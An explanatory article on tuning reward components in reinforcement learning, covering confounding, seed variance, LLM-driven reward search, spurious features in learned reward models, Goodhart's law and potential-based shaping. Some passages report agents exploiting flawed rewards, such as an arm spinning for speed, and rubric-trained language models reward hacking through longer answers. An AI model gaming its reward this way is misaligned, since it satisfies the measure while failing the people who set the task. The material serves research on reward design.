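# Noise and confounding when reward components are tuned from observed episodes

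## How do designers tune reward components, and what do they look at?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a physics simulator, a game or a set of problems for a language model, and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a start state to an end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. A training run is one complete training of an agent, often over thousands of episodes, and it produces one policy. Much in a run is random, including the agent's initial settings, the start states and the actions it tries while exploring. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much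 the results vary by chance.

Designers usually care about something simpler than the reward, such as whether the robot opened the door or what share of the answers were right. This task metric is often a poor training signal. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that such metrics tend to be sparse, with a 1 for success and a 0 for everything else, so an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore train on a denser reward that also gives credit for partial steps, and keep the task metric for judging the result.

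The denser reward is commonly a weighted sum:

r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Each c is a reward component, or term, a number that the software computes at every time step from what the agent did and what happened. Each w is the weight on the corresponding component. Ignoring the discount that many algorithms apply to later rewards, the return of an episode is also a weighted sum, w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₖCₖ, where each C is a component's total over the episode. For a language model, an episode might be one attempt at a problem, and the components might be a check of the final answer, a penalty on length and a score for format.

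*HORIZON* (2026) uses a reward with fourteen terms for a legged robot, with weights that range from −5.0 on the squared error in body height to −0.00000025 on squared joint acceleration. The terms have different units, so the size of a weight alone is a poor guide to how much its term matters.

A smaller example is a simulated robot arm that has to push a block across a table to a target. At the start of each episode the simulator puts the block in a random place within the arm's reach. The episode ends when the block arrives within 2 cm of the target, when it falls off the table, or after 200 time steps. The task metric is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the block arrives. The reward has five components, with weights that a designer might pick as a first guess:

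| Component | Value at each time step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Minus the distance from gripper to block, in metres | 1 |
| Pushing progress | Metres by which the block came nearer to the target | 100 |
| Smooth motion | Minus the squared change in the motor command since the last step | 0.1 |
| Effort | Minus the sum of the squared joint torques | 0.001 |
| Success | 1 on arrival at the target, otherwise 0 | 20 |

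Suppose the block starts 32 cm from the target and the arm delivers it in 120 steps. The component totals might be −9 for reaching, 0.30 for progress, −20 for smooth motion, −4,000 for effort and 1 for success. With the weights applied, the return is −9 + 30 − 2 − 4 + 20 = 35.

### One round of tuning

The designer trains an agent with these weights and one seed, then runs the trained policy for 100 episodes, of which 42 succeed. In the videos of the failures, the arm often hovers near the block without touching it. The logged reaching total is also lower in the failures, averaging −25 compared with −8 in the successes. The designer doubles the reaching weight from 1 to 2 and trains again. Now 51 of 100 episodes succeed, so the designer keeps the new weight and looks for the next thing to fix.

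After watching the same videos, the designer could have changed the environment instead. They might start the block closer to the gripper, end an episode early when the arm moves too far away, or loosen the success check from 2 cm to 4 cm. Such edits can also change what the success rate measures. If one policy scores 51 with nearby blocks and another scored 42 with blocks all over the table, the designer has to test both on the same start states and with the same check to know which is better.

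Reading the logs is observation, since the designer did not set the reaching total and only noted that it correlated with success. Doubling the weight and retraining is an intervention, based on the guess that a stronger incentive to reach for the block will cause more successes.

The guess can easily be wrong, because some weights hardly matter over a wide range. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) covers simulated human arms with a reward much like the one above, combining a completion bonus, a distance term and an effort term. In a choice reaction task without the effort term, every bonus weight between 0.5 and 100 gave 100% accuracy, and varying the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. Too large an effort weight, however, made the agent fail. If the reaching weight in the block-pushing task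 matters as little as those distance weights did, then something else caused the rise from 42 to 51.

Retraining is also the slow part of the round, so designers are tempted to learn what they can from episodes they already have. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of a simulated moon lander. The practitioners saw 15 pairs of recorded clips, with an expert's preference for each pair, and after every change the software recomputed each clip's return instead of retraining an agent. They adjusted the weights 44 to 50 times on average, depending on the feedback they got. In an hour-long exercise by Booth and colleagues, where trying out a reward meant training an agent, 30 experts tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is about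 what one would expect given that training an agent takes much longer than recomputing returns. Recomputed returns show whether a reward ranks old episodes as an expert would, but not what an agent will do after training on it.

### Eureka and the automated loop

Language models can do the designer's job. This approach goes back to *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 a description of the task and source code from the simulated environment. GPT-4 had to write a reward function as a program that reports each component separately.

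In each round GPT-4 independently writes 16 such programs. Eureka trains one policy under each, scores the policies on the task metric and keeps the reward whose policy scored highest. GPT-4 then gets that reward back with the value of every component at regular intervals during training, and each component's maximum, mean and minimum. It also gets the success rate and the episode length. The prompt adds rules of thumb for reading these statistics. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 must rewrite the whole reward. If a component's value hardly changes during training, the algorithm cannot optimise it as written, and GPT-4 may rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. If a component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 must rescale it to a proper range. GPT-4 then writes 16 new candidates.

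Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, and each search produced 80 candidates over five rounds. The prompt keeps only the latest winning candidate and its statistics, so GPT-4 has no record of earlier attempts. They did one training run for each candidate and five new runs for the final reward.

The statistics describe how the components changed while one agent trained under one reward. They don't compare training with a component to training without it. The 16 candidates are compared with each other, but they are separately written programs that can differ in several places at once, so their scores rank whole rewards rather than individual components.

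*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study that reimplements 14 methods of this kind, shows a real round of Eureka with eight candidate rewards for making a simulated arm press a button. The best reward led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. Eureka then returned the best reward to the language model, along with the training curves of components such as "reach", "press" and "center". A gap that wide separates a good reward from a useless one without statistics, but choosing among several decent candidates, or deciding which component to change next, requires finer judgement.

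Later systems still propose a reward, train a policy on it, evaluate the result and revise the reward, a loop that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls iterative reward design. Of the twelve methods in its table that learn from trained policies, eight feed component statistics back to the language model. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and according to the paper, later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. The automated designer therefore does much the same job as the person with the block-pushing arm.

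The systems differ in how they select agents, what feedback the language model gets, and what it may change. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had no task metric for selecting among their racing agents. A model that can interpret video compared the trained agents in pairs, and a person commented on the winner, but the language model still received the reward's values over the course of training. *Text2Touch* (2025), on robot hands that handle objects by touch, uses nearly the same feedback prompt as Eureka. One recorded edit cuts a weight from 0.8 to 0.5 to make a velocity penalty less dominant. In *SUN* (2026), the language model may change only the weights. It initially sets them by the role of each term, without having seen an attempt at the task. In one variant, it also gets a recorded attempt by an earlier policy and has to work out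 which components are blocking progress.

### How common trial and error is

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from companies and universities, all of whom had designed a reward within the past year. Twenty-two had refined their most recent reward by trial and error. When asked how they evaluated their rewards, 18 said they watched the agent after training, 12 watched it during training, 15 plotted a performance metric, and six plotted the return. Respondents could give more than one answer. When an agent got stuck at a poor level of performance, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the learning algorithm or its settings. Anyone who does both between two runs cannot tell which change affected the score. Booth and colleagues did not ask how many training runs each decision was based on.

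The other count comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 19 papers on self-driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors. For eight papers, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their reward. All eight times, they had set up a weighted sum and then changed its weights or terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers gave its reward, discount, termination rules and time-step length in full, so readers of the other nine could hardly have known whether the environment had changed along with the weights.

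Both samples are small and neither is random, but with 22 out of 24 in one and eight out of eight in the other, this is almost certainly the normal way to work. Knox and colleagues suspected the same of reinforcement learning in general, based on informal conversations with other researchers.

### Time steps, episodes and training runs

Evidence about a reward can be counted in units of three sizes, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. The smallest is the time step. In the button-pressing round, each candidate reward had a million time steps, but neighbouring steps are nearly identical because the arm barely moves between them.

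A hundred episodes from one policy, each with a fresh start state, are enough to estimate that policy's success rate to within about ten percentage points, and ten thousand are enough to estimate it to within one. But all of these episodes share whatever luck went into the policy's training. To find out how good the next policy would be with the same reward weights and a new seed, the designer has to run the training again.

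Muslimani and colleagues scored each reward on 125 episodes. These came from five training runs, with five saved versions of the policy per run and five episodes per version. This gives five independent trials of how good the reward is, one per training run.

A claim about a weight is a claim about training runs. The formula that *A Bird's-Eye View* gives for the aim of reward design makes this explicit. Let A be the learning procedure that turns a reward into a policy, F the task metric, and E the average over everything random in training and testing. The value of a reward R is then E[F(A(R))], and the effect of changing a weight, so that R becomes R′, is

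E[F(A(R′))] − E[F(A(R))]

The block-pushing designer has one draw of F(A(R)), measured at 42%, and one draw of F(A(R′)), measured at 51%. The 200 episodes make the estimate of each draw more precise but do not provide additional draws.

The designer can go wrong here in two ways. One is to mistake chance for an effect of the new weights. Training runs with identical reward weights end at different success rates (run-to-run variance), so the old weights might have reached 51% with another seed. More training runs with both the old and new weights make this error less likely.

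The other error is confounding, where something else affects both the component and success, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. In the block-pushing task, the start position can be a confounder. A block that starts close to the gripper with a clear path to the target keeps the reaching penalty small and is also easy to push to the target. Successful episodes will then have good reaching totals even if a heavier reaching weight does nothing for blocks that start far away. Collecting more episodes does not help, because the same association will appear in ten thousand episodes, only more clearly. Both errors can also occur in the same round, when a designer misled by the start positions makes a change that has no effect and a lucky seed then raises the score from 42 to 51.

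## Why can a component rise with success without causing it?

Three variables are enough for confounding. In the block-pushing task they could be the start position of the block, the smoothness of the arm's motion, and success:

smooth motion ← start position → success

Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Blocks that start near the gripper are easier to deliver. They also need only a short reach with few corrections, so the arm moves smoothly. No arrow connects smooth motion and success, so making the arm move more smoothly would not bring more blocks to the target.

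### Pooled and separate counts

Suppose the designer runs one trained policy for 160 episodes, 80 with near starts and 80 with far ones. The designer labels the half with the better smooth-motion totals "smooth" and the other half "jerky", then counts the successes:

| Start | Smooth episodes | Successes | Jerky episodes | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 60 | 48 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
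| Far | 20 | 4 (20%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| All | 80 | 52 (65%) | 80 | 28 (35%) |

Near starts succeed 80% of the time whether the arm is smooth or jerky, and far starts succeed 20% of the time either way. The 30-point gap in the bottom row arises because 60 of the 80 smooth episodes began near the gripper, compared with 20 of the 80 jerky ones. A designer who saw only that row would want to raise the weight on smooth motion.

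da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of causal methods, give the general formulas. Write z for the start type, near or far. The success rate among the smooth episodes in the log is

P(success | smooth) = Σ P(success | smooth, z) × P(z | smooth)

and the rate that would result from making the arm move smoothly in every episode is

P(success | do(smooth)) = Σ P(success | smooth, z) × P(z)

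The sums run over near and far starts, and "do" marks an intervention. The observed rate weights near starts by their share of the smooth episodes, which is 75%, so it comes to 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65. The rate under intervention weights them by their share of all episodes, which is 50%, so it comes to 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.50. For jerky motion the same sums give 0.35 and 0.50. Forcing the arm to be smooth or jerky would therefore make no difference. (Raising the weight and retraining is a different intervention again, since it changes the whole policy.)

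Confounding can also hide a real benefit. In an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, doctors give an aggressive treatment mostly to patients whose condition they sense is severe. Those patients do worse whatever the treatment, so the treatment looks harmful in the records even if it helps.

If the proportions in the table stay the same as the designer collects more episodes, the 95% confidence intervals for the gap between smooth and jerky episodes shrink like this:

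| Episodes | Gap with all starts pooled | Gap within start types, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 15 to 45 points | −14 to 14 points |
| 1,600 | 25 to 35 points | −4.5 to 4.5 points |
| 16,000 | 28.5 to 31.5 points | −1.4 to 1.4 points |

With 16,000 episodes, the designer can be almost certain that the gap is near 30 points, even though smooth motion has no effect on success. The error from chance shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, but the error from the mix of start positions stays the same however many episodes are collected.

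### Other routes to the same pattern

Training time, like start position, can link a component to success. Early in a run the arm flails and misses the block, and later it reaches the block, moves smoothly and delivers it. Any component that improves with practice will correlate with success over the run, even one that the designer could drop without hurting performance. Two curves that both climb steadily have a correlation near 1, whether or not they are connected. Eureka's feedback to GPT-4 has this weakness because it follows a single run.

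The policy's general competence has much the same effect. If a designer compares 16 policies trained under 16 rewards, the better ones will probably reach sooner, waste less effort and deliver more blocks. Competence differs from training time because two runs of equal length can end at different skill levels. It can also vary within one policy, which may handle blocks on the left of the table better than those on the right.

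Episode length matters because most components add up over time steps. In the successful episode described earlier, the effort total was −4,000 over 120 steps, or about −33 per step. An arm that used the same torques but never delivered the block would run to the 200-step limit and finish at about −6,700. Episode length also affects the reaching totals that led the designer to double a weight. If the successes lasted 120 steps on average, their total of −8 is −0.067 per step, and 200 steps at that distance would give −13. Length would then explain about 5 of the 17 points between the successes at −8 and the failures at −25.

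The direction of this effect depends on the termination rule. If an episode ends when the arm knocks the block off the table, a failure after 30 steps has a very small effort penalty. Changing when episodes end can therefore weaken or reverse a correlation without changing how the arm moves.

Answer length plays a similar role for language models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training on rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader checks an answer against. During one training run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Across 500 prompts at eight stages of training, longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with whether answers met the criteria that require something to be absent. Because answers grew longer as training went on, either length or training time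 could explain the pattern, and the paper makes no causal claim.

A likely cause can also turn out not to be the cause. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training made a model's answers less appropriate, and length looked like a possible reason. But appropriateness did not change in a length-matched variant whose answers were 42% shorter.

Sometimes the causation runs backwards, from success to the component. Suppose that episodes continued for all 200 steps even after the block arrived. The arm would then rest, its motor commands would stop changing, and its smooth-motion total would look good because it had succeeded:

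success → smooth motion

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, created this situation in a grid world where the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stops. In recorded episodes where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. They fitted rewards to comparisons of recorded episodes and trained agents on them, using five random seeds. In a version with lava in the way, a standard method gave an average return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83. The spread was large because the fitted reward favoured the spurious goal of calm water with some seeds but not others.

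Selection can produce a correlation between two things that have no connection at all. Suppose that smoothness and success are unrelated, and that 200 episodes divide evenly into 50 smooth successes, 50 smooth failures, 50 jerky successes and 50 jerky failures. The designer saves the clips that seem worth a second look, namely every success and every failure in which the arm thrashes about. Nobody saves the 50 smooth failures, in which the arm glides past the block and nothing much happens. Among the saved clips, all 50 smooth episodes succeed, compared with 50 of the 100 jerky ones. In the diagram, both arrows now point at the choice of clip:

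smooth motion → saved clip ← success

Watching only successes is misleading because a behavior that is common in them may be just as common in failures. If the arm approaches from the left in 90% of successful episodes, that means little until the designer checks how often it does so in failed ones.

Finally, a component can rise with success because designers changed several things at once. Suppose the designer raises the smooth-motion weight between two rounds and loosens the success check from 2 cm to 4 cm. The new logs have smoother motion and more successes. If the designer pools the old and new logs, smooth motion will predict success, even if the looser check accounts for the whole increase in successes. A new simulator version or a new grader for a language model can have the same effect.

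*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes a related problem in data for training language models. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the preference. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, spurious features are more likely when the answers come from a few pairs of models than when they come from a large, varied pool.

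### Rewards fitted to observed outcomes

A designer who raises the terms that go with success is fitting a reward to observed outcomes by hand. Preference-based reward learning does this with an algorithm. The input is a set of paired episodes, with a label for the better one in each pair. The algorithm adjusts a reward model, often a neural network, so that the better episodes get higher returns. The usual formula for the probability that episode B beats episode A is

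P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the model's total reward for an episode. A feature that merely accompanies better episodes can improve the fit as much as one that makes them better.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of this failure. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward, so they could label every pair correctly. The episodes came from an expert policy that took random actions 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the time. This mixture invites confounding by competence, because an episode with fewer random actions will be better in many respects at once. Tien and colleagues fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons for each task, trained new agents on it with three seeds, and compared them with agents trained on the true reward:

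| Task | Fitted reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on fitted reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm's fingertip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the fitted reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so the problem was in the reward, not in the training that followed.

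The spurious features were easy to identify afterwards. In the fingertip task, arm speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward, and the trained agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. In the feeding task's recordings, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the signed distance to the mouth predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the mouth, then past it to behind the patient's head.

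More data helped some tasks much more than others. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, accuracy rose in all three tasks, but success rose only from 4% to 10% in the fingertip task and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. In feeding, it rose from 5.7% to 60.3%. For a simulated runner, the two larger datasets gave a roughly correct reward, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the true reward depending almost entirely on forward speed. The number of comparisons also overstates the amount of data, since all 52,326 come from pairing up 324 episodes.

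The reward model's input features also mattered. In the fingertip task, success improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed features with no influence on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. Removing such features did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the distance to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

In one variant, a simulated labeller skipped every pair in which both episodes scored below a threshold, like the designer who watches only selected clips. The reward fitted to the remaining labels was at least as accurate on test pairs as one fitted to a full set of correct labels, but agents trained on it did far worse. High accuracy on episodes like the recorded ones is therefore weak evidence that a reward has the right terms.

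*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) tested the problem more directly by swapping the spurious feature, colour. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task's training data the larger cube always had the same colour. With camera images as input, a standard reward model for picking up the cube was right on 83.3% of pairs with the usual colours and 16.7% after the swap. For pulling, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%. Scores this far below 50% mean the model had mostly learned colour. The damage was less consistent when the model received the simulator's state variables instead of images. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 54.0% for picking up but stayed at 98.7% for pushing.

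Hwang and colleagues also reproduced the effect of a changed environment. In one pushing task, the preferred episodes had a blue background and the others had a grey one. When they swapped the backgrounds, the standard model's accuracy was 23.3%.

In the cube experiments, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the standard methods, and more varied training data helped more. When Hwang and colleagues trained one model on four tasks, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, accuracy on images after the swap rose from 16.7% to 53.3% for picking up and from 5.3% to 58.7% for pulling. Accuracy rose above 95% in all four tasks when each comparison came with a stated reason, such as that the cube was larger.

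### Spurious features in rewards for language models

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest match to a designer's weighted sum. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric and used 89 of its items as reward components. Three open models each scored answers on these items and ranked the same answers using the constitution as a guide. Gaebler and colleagues then fitted each model's weights to its rankings. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, sycophancy (a tendency to side with the user) received a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for another model and negative for the third.

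We can't tell from the sign whether Gemma favoured agreement itself or something that tended to accompany it. Either way, a weight fitted to observed rankings rewarded the opposite of what the constitution prescribes. Because the component had a name, Gaebler and colleagues could spot and correct the error.

Most reward models for language are neural networks without named components, so researchers have to test for spurious features by experiment. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a spurious feature by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a training set. In the test set, they added it to 30% of both. A standard reward model trained on the altered data picked the better answer 59.2% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the same kind of model trained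 on unaltered data. The base model had already learned to favour the phrase, which may have made the effect larger than the planted correlation alone would have.

Such features also occur without being planted. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, most of them near the top of a standard benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. On school mathematics problems, the length of correct answers also affected the scores from all five. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them. The developers of those newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

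Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain why a simplified model that weights features linearly can keep relying on a spurious feature even with unlimited data. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average. The feature may also correlate with a real quality and receive some of the weight that quality should get. Both effects depend only on the distribution of the data, so more comparisons from the same source don't remove them.

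Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature, and pick the winner at random. For the block-pushing arm, a tie could be two successful episodes from the same start position, one smooth and one jerky.

### Which routes adjustment can remove

To adjust for a variable is to compare episodes that share its value and then average the results, as with the near and far starts. A regression can do this for several variables at once. The log has to contain the variable, and each of its values needs both smooth and jerky episodes. The variable also must not be a result of the component or of success. These conditions hold for some routes and fail for others:

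| Route | Can adjusting for a measured variable remove it? |
|---|---|
| Easy start states | Yes, if the log records the start state in enough detail |
| Training time | Yes, by comparing episodes from the same saved policy |
| Episode length | Only partly. Averages per step remove the adding-up, but length is itself partly a result of success |
| Competence | Only partly. Using one saved policy helps, but skill still varies from situation to situation |
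| Success causing the component | No. The designer has to measure the component early in the episode, before success can affect it |
| Watching selected episodes | Usually not. The designer has to go back to all episodes or a random sample |
| Several changes at once | Only if some runs made one change without the other |

Adjusting for everything in the log, including episode length, is a bad idea. In the block-pushing task, for example, every episode that reaches 200 steps without a delivery is a failure, so we learn nothing about success by comparing episodes of that length. Comparing all episodes over their first 20 steps, before any block has arrived, avoids the problem.

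It also matters whether a designer adjusts across all the data or within groups. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-examined a published correction for length in five reward models. On one set of prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all answers. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were larger in size than before. This is the reverse of the smooth-motion table, with almost no association in the pooled data and a clear one within groups. Training often compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more.

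Adjustment doesn't help when a cause is missing from the log. When Tien and colleagues hid food-particle information from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The trained robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent that also lacked this information still succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

Removing one spurious feature can also leave related ones in place. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to a language model's reward and trained with four seeds per setting. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also became more confident and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

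## What happens to the correlation once the weight is changed and the agent retrained?

Suppose the designer of the block-pushing arm has ruled out confounding by experiment. Before each episode, the software chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to filter the motor commands so that the arm moves more smoothly. Filtered episodes succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%. Because the choice doesn't depend on start positions or any other factor that could affect success, with enough episodes the designer can conclude that smoother motion causes more deliveries.

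That conclusion holds for the policy that produced the episodes. Raising the weight on smooth motion and retraining produces another policy, which may get its smoothness in another way. The successful episode described earlier had a smooth-motion total of −20, and its other components added up to 37 after weighting. Now imagine an arm that reaches the block and then rests against it until time runs out. It might have a smooth-motion total of −5 and −11 from everything else. Their returns depend on the smooth-motion weight as follows:

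| Behaviour | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the block | 35 | 17 | −63 |
| Reach the block and rest | −11.5 | −16 | −36 |

Above a weight of 3.2, the agent earns more reward by resting than by delivering. The success rate will therefore collapse unless the agent learns to push much more smoothly during retraining, even though smoother motion did help the old policy.

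### Observed values and set weights

The designer has measured one quantity and needs another:

| | Observed value | Set weight |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | P(success \| C = c, π) | E[F(A(w))] |
| Meaning | Success rate among episodes of policy π in which the component's total is c | Expected success rate after training with weight w |
| What varies | The component's total, from episode to episode | The weight, from one training run to another |
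| What stays fixed | The policy | The learning setup and the other weights |

The second quantity is an average over the policies that training might produce:

E[F(A(w))] = Σ P(π | w) × (success rate of π)

The weight affects success only through P(π | w), the probability that training with weight w produces policy π. A log from a single policy contains no information about how that probability changes with the weight. The coin-toss experiment doesn't provide it either, because it changes the motion but not the policy.

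### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem in the 1970s. They fitted equations to past data on inflation, output and investment, then used the equations to predict what a new government policy would do. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that the equations summarise decisions people made under the old policy. People decide differently when the policy changes, so the equations change with it. ("Policy" here means the government's rule, which corresponds to the reward weights. The agent's policy corresponds to the behaviour of firms and consumers.)

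His best-known example is the Phillips curve, a relationship in which higher inflation goes with higher output or lower unemployment. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When prices rise faster than they expected, they partly mistake this for higher demand for their own goods and produce more:

output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation)

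Say k is 0.5 and sellers expect the usual 2% inflation. In years with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and a statistician will find a stable trade-off. If the government then raises average inflation to 4% permanently, sellers come to expect it, and output returns to normal. Surprise inflation does raise output in the model, so the trade-off isn't due to confounding. It disappears because steady inflation no longer surprises sellers.

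The errors can be large. Lucas examined published estimates of how a tax credit affects investment. The estimates assumed that firms expect any change in the credit to be permanent, but firms have more reason to invest quickly if they expect the credit to end soon. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large.

Lucas accepted that econometric models forecast well over short periods, but he denied that this made them useful for comparing economic policies. Similarly, smooth motion could be an excellent predictor of which episodes will succeed under the agent's current policy, but a poor guide to how heavily to weight it in the reward.

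The analogy with reward design is imperfect, because Lucas's argument gives definite predictions only when people understand the new rule. A reinforcement learning agent does not need to understand its reward weights, because it adapts by training on the new reward for thousands of episodes, although it may not find the best response in that time.

### Causal and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law, also from economics, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The regressional mechanism concerns selection for noise, and the adversarial mechanism involves agents with goals of their own. The other two, causal and extremal, explain most of what can go wrong with an accurately measured correlation.

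In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without affecting learning. Coaching general test-taking skills can raise scores on two related tests but may make each score a worse predictor of the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as a possible case in language models, since selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

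Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range where the relationship was observed. Sometimes the designer has fitted too simple a curve, such as a straight line to a relationship that bends outside that range. In other cases the relationship itself is different there, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. The resting arm is the second kind of case. If the logged smooth-motion totals all lie between −40 and −15, the designer can't tell from them that a total of −5 means the arm has stopped pushing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

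Manheim and Garrabrant discuss incentives separately, as "cobra effects", named after a story about people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A reward weight is an incentive in this sense, but the agent's response to it can still produce a causal or an extremal failure.

Neither kind necessarily causes serious harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed. Over-optimising may merely be useless, but it can do harm when very large discrepancies are fairly common.

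### A shaping term that looks harmful

The gap between observed values and set weights is widest for a class of terms whose effect on the optimal policy is known exactly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

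γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the total over an episode with states s₀ to s_N is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last states cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. All policies receive the same amount from a given start, so the term cannot change their ranking. Multiplying the term by a weight w changes the amount to −wΦ(s₀), which is still the same for every policy, even if w is zero or negative.

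Now consider three logged episodes. In the third, the time limit interrupts the recording, and the software doesn't set the last potential to zero:

| Episode | Potential at start | Potential at end | Total of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success from a near start | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Success from a far start | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Failure from a far start, cut off by the time limit | 2 | 5 | +3 |

If the log contains 40 episodes of the first type, 10 of the second and 50 of the third, the term averages −6.8 in successes and +3 in failures. A designer going by these averages would cut the weight or reverse its sign, although no choice of weight can change which policy is optimal. Adjusting for the start position doesn't remove the negative correlation, because among far starts the term still totals −2 in successes and +3 in failures.

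This depends on how the learning algorithm treats the time limit. If it treats the limit as an interruption, it adds an estimate of the return still to come. From a potential of 5, the remaining shaping would total −5, so the algorithm in effect counts 3 − 5 = −2, the same as for a success from that start. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this treatment in a gridworld with two goals. An agent that included the estimate learned to go for the more rewarding goal every time, which is optimal without a time limit, while a standard agent did not.

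If the algorithm instead treats the limit as a real ending, the designer has to set the potential to zero there, which again gives −2. Otherwise the +3 rewards the agent for ending in a promising state, and the guarantee fails. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent should prefer the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

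The block-pushing reward contains something similar to such a term. If the pushing-progress term counts backward movement as negative, it is a shaping term whose potential is minus the distance to the target. A block that starts 32 cm away and ends 2 cm away gives a total of 0.30 whatever route it takes. But the designer hasn't set the final potential to zero, so a failed episode gets more reward if the block ends close to the target than if it ends far away, and the weight can affect which policy is best.

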